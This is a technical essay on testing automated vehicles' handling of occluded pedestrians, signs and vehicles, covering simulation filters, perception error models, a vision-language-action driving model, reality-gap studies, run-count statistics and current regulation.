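A collision behind an occluder may have nothing to do with the occluder. University of Waterloo's *Generating Occlusion-Caused Collision Test Scenarios* describes a way to remove such cases from a set of simulated tests. It works as follows:

1. The software loads a recorded traffic scene from nuPlan, a simulator and dataset with 1,500 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore.
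2. It adds two vehicles, one to block the view and one to come into conflict with another vehicle.
3. It runs the scene with the occlusion and keeps it only if there is a collision.
4. It runs the scene again without the occlusion and keeps it only if there is no collision.

In one of the resulting scenes, a car turns left through a junction while another drives straight across. A third vehicle, halfway through its own left turn, blocks their view of each other.

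Earlier methods added only the vehicle that blocks the view and relied on recorded traffic to provide the conflicting vehicle. The Waterloo team adds both vehicles to make a collision more likely. It chooses their positions from a chart of 23 collision patterns, which depend on how the two conflicting vehicles move relative to each other and where the blocking vehicle is. The team reports that its method produces such collisions more efficiently and with more variety than earlier work.

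Ma and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many collisions the second filter might remove. In their anticipation tests, the planner PDM-Closed, which also controls the vehicles in the Waterloo project, collided with pedestrians in 83.8% of encounters when occluders blocked its view and in 53.5% when they did not. If every collision that happened with a clear view also happened with a blocked one, only 36% of the blocked-view collisions would pass the filter. The share is also 36% for collisions with vehicles. The Waterloo project uses different scenes, so the share there could be much higher or lower.

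The runs with and without the obstructed view must differ only in what the vehicle can detect. If the tester removes a parked truck to reveal a pedestrian behind it, the car also gains room to steer round the pedestrian. In a simulator, the tester can leave the truck in place and send the planning software data about the objects behind it. On a track, the tester could replace the truck with a low obstacle of the same footprint, to clear the view without giving the car more room.

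Scenes can also pass the filters by chance. If a scene ends in a collision half the time whether or not anything blocks the view, it will still pass both filters one time in four, because it has a 50% chance of a collision in the first run and a 50% chance of none in the second. Repeating each kind of run several times would identify most of these scenes.

Even a correctly filtered collision does not show which part of the system failed. The occlusion may have made the collision unavoidable, or the car may have had time to react after the other vehicle appeared, as the planner PDM-Closed often did in tests by Ma and colleagues. The car may also have approached too fast.

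The filter also affects any comparison between planners, because scenes that PDM-Closed failed are harder for PDM-Closed than for a planner with different weaknesses. A second planner could avoid half of the collisions without being any better overall.

### Errors added to the object list

With access to the software, a tester can locate the fault more directly by changing what the planning software receives. A practical procedure has five steps:

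1. During the failed run, record the object list, the planned path and the car's actual motion against the same clock.
2. Compare the object list with the target's true position. This gives the time of the first detection, the length of any gaps and the error in position.
3. Repeat the run with a correct object list. If the car still fails, planning or control is at fault.
4. Add one of the recorded errors to the correct list, such as a detection that arrives 0.8 s late. If the failure returns, that error is enough to cause it.
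5. Compare the planned motion with the actual motion. A large difference suggests a fault in control.

The last step matters because a car can fail to carry out a good plan. A car travelling at 30 mph that plans to stop at a sign by braking at 5 m/s² needs 18 m. If the road is wet and the tyres provide only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 36 m and will pass the sign, even if it detected the sign and started braking exactly when planned.

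Some failures happen only when two errors combine. If a car has 1.2 s to start braking, it can tolerate a detection that is 0.8 s late or a braking system that takes 0.6 s to respond, but not both. Fixing either error would prevent the collision, so reporting only one as the cause would be misleading.

A perception error model automates the fourth step. It takes the true list of objects in a simulated scene and returns the list a real perception system might produce, with some objects missing or in the wrong place. The simulator does not have to generate camera images or laser points, which saves a lot of computing.

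*CoPEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2022) used such a model to test Apollo in closed-loop simulation. The car approached a junction at about 10 m/s with a green light, while a parked truck hid a pedestrian near a bus shelter. When the car came within 20 m, she began to cross at 1 m/s, putting them on course to collide about 2 s later. Apollo did not swerve in these runs, so it had to brake to avoid her.

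The model included the pedestrian in the object list with a probability equal to the visible share of her surface. It also added a random error to her position, with a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction.

The researchers then simulated "cooperative perception", in which sensors at the roadside or in other vehicles send their detections to the car. They added 20 such viewpoints and delayed the information by up to 1.5 s. A run counted as a pass if the car reached its destination and stayed more than 0.5 m from everyone.

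| Information given to Apollo | Passes out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Correct list, including hidden objects | 500 |
| Car's own perception, with errors | 426 |
| 20 extra viewpoints, no delay | 499 |
| 20 extra viewpoints, 0.5 s delay | 474 |
| 20 extra viewpoints, 1 s delay | 323 |
| 20 extra viewpoints, 1.5 s delay | 0 |

Apollo's planner could handle this scene when its information was correct, so the 74 failures in the second row came from the information it was given rather than an existing planning fault. A collision count from ordinary driving would show the cause much less clearly. A more cautious planner might still have passed some of the 74 tests by slowing down for the truck.

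The 74 failures also mix three effects. The car's own perception lost the pedestrian when she was completely hidden behind the truck, often missed her when she was partly visible, and misjudged her position. The correct list included her even while she was completely hidden, which no onboard camera could do. Two more sets of runs would separate these effects. In the first, the list would include the pedestrian, at her correct position, as soon as any part of her was visible. The second would add the missed detections but no position errors.

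The delayed runs show how late information can arrive before Apollo fails. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 7.1 m to stop. To stop 0.5 m short of a pedestrian 20 m away, it must start braking within about 1.2 s. A delay of 1 s leaves Apollo 0.2 s to react, which may explain why it passed just under two thirds of those runs. After 1.5 s, the car is 5 m from the pedestrian and would have to brake at 10 m/s² to avoid hitting her. That is more than a dry road normally allows, so the zero in the last row doesn't indicate a fault in Apollo's planning.

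Piazzoni and colleagues conclude that cooperative perception worsens performance when the delay is long. This may be partly because their model delays the whole combined list of detections, apparently including the car's own. A real car could keep using its own sensors without delay, and would then probably do no worse than the 426 passes achieved without cooperative perception.

An error model is useful only if its errors resemble those of real detectors. Gilroy and colleagues found that detectors generally missed many more pedestrians once over half of the body was hidden, whereas this model gets steadily worse as soon as any of the body is hidden. It may also detect pedestrians too often at high occlusion levels. If each object list is an independent draw and Apollo receives ten a second, a pedestrian who is only 20% visible has a 67% chance of being detected at least once within half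 a second. Real detections in successive frames are not independent, as with the sign behind moving branches.

### Models without an object list

An end-to-end model may not produce an object list, so a tester can't delay or remove a detection in it. Some models output a list of detected objects alongside the planned path, but the path may not depend on that list. A tester can still change the input and measure how much the driving changes.

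In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with Impromptu-VLA, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters. Models of this kind take images and text and output a driving path or driving actions. Impromptu-VLA receives one forward-facing camera image at a time and text describing the car's state and its previous 3 s of driving.

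The researchers removed the image, replaced it with random noise or reduced its resolution. They also discarded or rearranged its "tokens", the pieces of encoded image that the model processes. For each change, they measured, without retraining the model, how far the model's planned paths were from the recorded ones in nuScenes, an open-loop test. They also ran the model 30 times per scenario in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator of dangerous encounters that gives safer driving a higher score.

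| Change to the image | Path error (open-loop) | Safety score (closed-loop) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 m | 1.555 | 76.6% |
| Replaced with noise | 0.323 m | 1.471 | 73.7% |
| Removed | 0.333 m | 1.328 | 79.3% |
| Resolution reduced by 75% | 0.318 m | 1.132 | 83.9% |
| Resolution reduced by 90% | 0.319 m | 1.066 | 85.0% |
| 90% of tokens discarded at random | 0.322 m | 1.396 | 78.8% |
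| All tokens shuffled | 0.318 m | 1.446 | 78.0% |
| Token positions shuffled | 0.317 m | 1.310 | 81.4% |
| Tokens shuffled in large blocks | 0.325 m | 1.680 | 73.1% |

Removing the image increased the path error by only about 2 cm. The model could apparently plan most paths from the car's recent motion, since a car that has driven straight at a steady speed for 3 s will often keep doing so. Hiding an entire stop sign from this model could therefore have almost no effect on its path error in an open-loop test.

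Removing the image lowered the closed-loop safety score by 14.6%, and most of the other changes also had moderate effects. Reducing the resolution by 90% lowered the score more, by 31.5%. A poor image may have misled the model, whereas with no image it could rely only on the car's motion. If so, a partly hidden target could in principle cause a worse response than a fully hidden one.

The small differences should be interpreted with caution. Shuffling the tokens in large blocks raised the safety score by 8%. He and colleagues suggest that the scrambled image made the model drive more conservatively, but the increase could also be due to chance. Discarding half of the tokens by a different method lowered the score by 17.4%, while discarding 90% lowered it by only 6.4%.

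Even with a normal image, the model collided in 76.6% of runs, which left few collision-free runs that could become collisions without the image. Without it, the model collided in 79.3% of runs. This small difference may mean that the model makes little use of images, or that it uses them but rarely well enough to avoid these collisions. In one run with a stationary car ahead, it began to slow down with the image but continued along its path without it, so it does not ignore images altogether.

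These changes affected the whole image, and the study covers only one model. It does not show how that model responds to a half-hidden pedestrian, or that other end-to-end models depend as little on the camera image. But it reveals a serious problem with judging such models by comparison with a control run. A model that makes little use of the image will respond in much the same way however much of the target is hidden, and its flat response curve could be mistaken for excellent perception.

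The remedy is a third kind of run in which the target is absent and everything else, including the occluder, stays the same. For a stop sign behind a van, the results might look like this:

| Sign in full view | Sign partly hidden | No sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | Drives on | The visible part of the sign was enough |
| Stops | Drives on | Drives on | The occlusion prevented the response |
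| Stops | Stops | Stops | Something other than the sign caused the stop |
| Drives on | Drives on | Drives on | The car does not respond to this sign even in full view |

Only the first two rows give evidence of how much of the sign the car needs. Without the third kind of run, a tester could not tell the first row from the third and might credit the camera with a stop the car would have made on an empty street.

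## What a test result says about real roads

Tracing a failure to the camera or the planner explains what went wrong in one test. The failure is evidence about real roads only if the system perceives the test occlusion as it would a real one, the tester has enough independent runs, and similar occlusions occur in traffic.

### The same drive in simulation and in reality

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco ran the same driving tests in four set-ups.

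| Set-up | Vehicle | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated, from the real vehicle's current position |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated objects added |
| Real world | Real | Real |

The researchers tested two driving systems on a Donkey Car, a small open-source model car, using two indoor tracks, the larger measuring 6 by 5 m. One system was an end-to-end model that steered from camera images and was trained on real laps in one of the two rooms. The other found obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. Both had to stay on the track and avoid two obstacles.

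The simulated images of scenes with obstacles scored 0.21 on the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical to the real image, and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The mixed-reality score is high partly because most of each image is a real photograph, so it is weak evidence that the added object looks real. The object's realism matters most if it is the occluder.

The study also observed the driving. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the track.

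| Scene | Driving system | Software simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straights | Both | None | None | None | None |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, one obstacle partly hidden | End-to-end | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
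| Unfamiliar room, one obstacle partly hidden | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation made the end-to-end model look worse than it was in one scene and better in another. In the bend scene, the model failed every simulated run and passed every real one, probably because the simulated images looked unlike its training images. In the unfamiliar room, the reverse happened. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to the real room's background, which the simulation did not reproduce well. The partly hidden obstacle may also have contributed, but no runs showed it in full view for comparison.

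The depth sensor's result is the most worrying for occlusion tests. When the researchers gave its planner the obstacles' true positions, the planner passed all eight runs of the bend scene in both simulation and reality. Perception had therefore caused the four real-world failures, and the simulated sensor was too good to reproduce them. The researchers attribute these failures to obstacles that came into view late, as obstacles behind an occluder also do.

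Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size cars and better simulators, but to a different degree. Their failure counts can't be used to correct the results of another simulation, such as the one in the NIST stop-sign study. NIST's two runs with a real car are too few to show whether its simulated distances are too long or too short.

### Adding virtual objects to a real scene

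Mixed reality reproduced the real results best, but it is harder to do well when objects hide one another. The software in this study drew virtual objects on top of the camera image, so a virtual bush could cover a real sign, but a virtual child behind a real van would appear in front of it. The depth data did not have this problem because the software kept the nearer of the real and virtual distances at each point.

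The virtual object also has to be placed accurately. For one obstacle 1.6 m from the car, the boxes around the real and virtual versions had an overlap of 0.68 (shared area divided by combined area). If the error was entirely sideways, the virtual obstacle was off by 19% of its width. The same error in an occluder could change the occlusion level of an equally wide target by up to 19 percentage points.

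*Carrying out the first evaluation test campaign in a controlled environment*, by Régnier, Boudali and colleagues, describes mixed-reality tests of a full-size car by the French research institute Inria. In February 2023, Inria's automated Renault Zoé drove on a test track while software added virtual vehicles to its lidar data. In one closed-loop test of full occlusion, a bus approached a junction from the right with a car hidden behind it. The Zoé hit the hidden car in at least three runs on one day. In another run, its software did not detect the car, but the Zoé missed both vehicles because it happened to be travelling at a suitable speed.

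Nobody was in danger in these collisions, and the bus and the car could repeat their movements exactly. But the team lacked an accurate record of the scene, so its analysis was mostly limited to describing each run.

### How many runs are enough

If a car fails in a fraction p of encounters, the probability that it passes n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 5% and 59 runs, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. A car that fails at least 5% of the time therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 runs, so if a car does pass them all, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. With 58 runs the probability is 5.1%, so 58 passes are not quite enough for 95% confidence.

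| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A failure rate of 5% would still be dangerous on the road, because a car that met ten half-hidden stop signs a week would drive through one every two weeks on average. A much better car, with a true failure rate of 1%, would have only a 55% chance of passing all 59 runs of the test.

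These numbers apply to one set of conditions. Four occlusion levels in three kinds of weather, by day and by night, make 24 combinations. Testing each one 59 times would take 1,416 runs, which is easy in a simulator but very slow on a track.

Small samples also make it hard to compare set-ups. In the model-car study, the system with the depth sensor was tested in mixed reality and in the real world, and failed four of eight runs in each. The true failure rates could still be very different, because each result is compatible with any rate from about 16% to 84%. Even the gap between no failures in simulation and four in reality could be chance. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur in about 8% of such comparisons.

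### Repeated runs of one scene

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent samples of the encounters the car will have on the road, which repeated runs of one scene are not. Suppose a car always fails at 10% of junctions, where a sign is hidden in a way its software can't handle, and always passes at the rest. A tester who picks one junction at random and does 59 runs there has a 90% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that the failure rate is below 5%, when it is actually 10%.

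A standard correction for repeated runs is:

effective number of runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scene, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same scene. If ρ is 0, every run counts in full. If ρ is 1, each scene counts as one run, however often the tester repeats it. With 59 runs of a single scene and a correlation of 0.9, the effective number of runs is 1.1.

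Repeated runs of the same test case can be strongly correlated. An automated vehicle met a stopped vehicle in 252 runs, three for each of 84 cases. The outcome was the same in all three runs of every case, so the 252 runs gave about as much information as 84 independent runs.

A large dataset can have the same weakness. In another part of the French campaign, researchers filmed 100 people, each walking the same route twice in each of three kinds of weather, both by day and by night. The resulting 1,200 videos show only those 100 people and one scene, in which the parked car, shrubs and signs never moved. The videos are well suited to measuring the effect of fog, because everything else stays the same, but much less suited to estimating how often a system would miss pedestrians on other streets.

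Testers still need to repeat runs to find intermittent faults, such as the Mercedes releasing its brakes in ADAC's weather hall. But once they know how much the outcome varies within a scene, they usually learn more from a new junction, occluder or pedestrian than from another repeat.

### How often each occlusion occurs

Even a large and varied test can give a misleading failure rate if its occlusions are much more or less severe than those in traffic. The table shows why, with invented figures for a car that encounters 10,000 stop signs.

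| Share of the sign hidden (invented) | Signs | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 9,500 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 20–60% | 400 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Over 60% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The car would fail about 33 times. If only 20 of the signs were more than 60% hidden, the same car with the same test results would fail about 9 times. Predicting failures on the road therefore requires knowing how often heavy occlusion occurs, which is hard to measure because it is rare.

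*Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) gives a rough figure for how often pedestrians may be occluded. Of 1,000 front-camera images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of driving recordings, 12.2% had a detected person close to or overlapping with a detected vehicle, which Hüger uses as a sign of possible occlusion.

This figure could be too high, because it includes people standing in full view in front of a parked car, or too low, because it leaves out anyone the detector missed. The undercount may be large, because the detector missed 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in a random sample of 200 of these images.

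The figure is also based on images rather than encounters. A car waiting at a crossing may record the same half-hidden pedestrian in dozens of images, while a child who runs out from behind a van appears in only a few. The finding that over 70% of pedestrians in the Caltech dataset were occluded at some point is based on people, so the two figures are not comparable. Neither gives the number of encounters per kilometre at each occlusion level, which the calculation for the road requires.

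### Occlusion in fog and darkness

Combinations of conditions are even rarer. Only two of the 1,000 images counted as night or low light. If darkness and possible occlusion by a vehicle were unrelated, about one image in 4,100 would have both. A tester would then need about 240,000 images to collect 59 with both conditions, and those 59 would have to come from separate encounters.

Testing the conditions separately is not enough, because two moderate problems can have a larger combined effect than the separate tests suggest. In the study that covered pedestrians with a cardboard box or a brick wall, using the box and removing colour together reduced detections by 26.8%, more than the sum of the reductions from each change alone. This is only indirect evidence about dark streets, because removing colour from an image is not the same as darkening the scene.

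Simulators can produce any combination of conditions, but not always realistically. In the French campaign, the fog in one simulator barely thickened with distance, so the researchers added motionless smoke and adjusted it until the result looked acceptable. A recognition model might still respond differently to smoke than to fog. A simulated test of a half-hidden pedestrian in fog could therefore misrepresent both the occlusion and the fog.

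### Separate results for each condition

An average over all images can hide poor results in rare conditions. Hüger, who works at the automotive software company Cariad, proposes a protocol called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC) to prevent this. A "slice" is a set of images that share a condition, such as pedestrians near vehicles, distant pedestrians or night scenes. The protocol works as follows:

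1. Engineers list dangerous conditions. A language model can suggest some, which the engineers then review.
2. Simple rules tag the images. For example, an image with low average brightness counts as a night scene.
3. Each condition receives a weight, which rises with how severe a missed hazard would be, how often the condition occurs, how hard it is to detect the hazard, and how likely people are to trust the system too much.
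4. Each image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its conditions, and the images with the highest scores go into the test set.
5. The report gives the results and states which conditions have too few images to support a conclusion.

Occlusion by a vehicle has the highest weight, at 0.23, followed by night at 0.19 and small or distant pedestrians at 0.15. The protocol allows a result even when the evidence for a condition is thin, as long as the tester says so.

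Hüger tried the protocol on the 1,000 images with a small version of the YOLO detector. This tested only recognition.

| | 200 random images | 200 images chosen by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Possible occlusion by a vehicle | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrians | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Night or low light | 0% | 1.0% |
| Labelled pedestrians missed | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian and a listed condition | 34.0% | 98.5% |

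Most of the rise from 34.0% to 98.5% comes from choosing images that have at least one of the listed conditions, which the protocol does by design. Only these images can count towards the score, and they made up 366 of the 1,000. Random selection would therefore average only about 37%, even if the detector missed someone in every one of them.

The night results show why the last step is useful. The protocol selected both night images in the collection, but two images are far too few to draw any conclusion from, so more need to be recorded. An average over all 200 images would have hidden this shortage.

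Hüger presents RISC as a proof of concept. Its tags come partly from a detector, so the most heavily hidden pedestrians are the most likely to be missing from the occlusion slice. Hüger cautions that the miss rates describe a deliberately difficult selection and do not estimate the detector's general reliability. An occlusion test would need narrower slices, with separate results for each occlusion level and for the driving response.

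### Tuning to a published test

A published test lets manufacturers check their own cars and lets others reproduce the results, but it also lets developers tune their systems to the test. If a child dummy always steps out from between parked cars, as in Euro NCAP's protocol, a developer could train the system on that dummy and arrangement. The car might then do very well in the test but respond no better than before when a child comes out from behind a hedge.

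This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a system on the same 20 scenes, and each version has a true pass rate of 80%. If the versions' results are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one version passes 19 or 20 of the scenes. The developer would probably choose that version, although it is no better than the others.

The best protection against a car being fitted to the test is to keep some scenes secret and compare its results on the secret and published scenes. A car that passes 95% of the published scenes but only 75% of equally difficult secret ones has probably been fitted to the published ones. Once the developer has seen and worked on the secret scenes, the tester has to replace them.

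Varying the known scenes also helps, because a system tuned to one speed or distance is then likely to fail at others. The original version of UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, leaves the independent technical service to choose and vary the exact parameters of each test, according to Hoss and colleagues. For occlusion, the tester should also change the type of occluder and the part of the target it hides. Régnier and colleagues list "AI overfitting tests" among the subjects of the French campaign, so test organisations are aware that systems can be overfitted to known tests.

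### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The official accounts of the main rules and standards do not mention any requirement tied to a specific level of occlusion, such as stopping for a pedestrian who is 50% hidden. As of October 2026, the rules and standards mostly call for manufacturers to identify dangerous situations and provide evidence that the vehicle can handle them.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, under separate international agreements. The UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless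 more than a fifth of them do.

The co-chair of the group that drafted both sets of rules said they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The Global Technical Regulation also requires virtual, track and real-world tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

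This approach leaves the manufacturer to choose which occlusions to test and to justify the choice. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed guidance on how to judge whether tests cover enough situations. The Commission lists the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, and acknowledges that none is enough by itself (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Occlusion is not a separate item, so one manufacturer could present results for signs 30% hidden and another for signs 70% hidden.

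The older UN Regulation No. 157 comes closer to a measurable limit. Its original text sets a 0.72 s condition for vehicles that cut in, but this is a minimum time in view and doesn't specify how much of the vehicle must be visible. Hoss and colleagues add that the regulation's tests should place small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the sensors' required field of view. This checks how far to the side the sensors reach, not how they handle occlusion.

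Under the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must supplement the required tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. Slides from DG GROW, the European Commission department for industry, list a minimum set of scenarios that includes pedestrians and cyclists crossing the road, but give no occlusion level for these crossings. A 2026 amendment adds selected scenarios for automated valet parking, where rows of parked cars routinely hide people.

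ISO 21448 is the international standard on hazards that arise without any fault in the vehicle, for example when a working camera can't recognise a half-hidden pedestrian. Hoss and colleagues reviewed the 2019 version, ISO/PAS 21448, which told manufacturers to identify events that could trigger dangerous behaviour and to assess their effects. An occlusion can be such an event. The 2019 version gave examples of what to consider when testing perception but did not specify the tests. ISO replaced it with a full standard in 2022, so the review is evidence of the general approach, not the current wording.

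UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, also relies on a safety case. The version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed required manufacturers to support claims about perception with at least the rates of missed and falsely reported objects, but did not prescribe how to run the tests. A manufacturer could report these rates for each occlusion level, which would be much more informative than a single average.

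The United States takes part in the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation, but the regulation does not automatically become US law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, but can decline if it explains why in writing. In the notice, NHTSA asked the public whether the proposed requirements and test procedures were feasible and whether they conflicted with existing US standards.

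NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on which topics to cover, and it plans to release drafts as separate chapters, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. In the meantime, the agency can investigate a collision to find out how the vehicle behaved near an obstructed view, as it is doing in the Santa Monica case.
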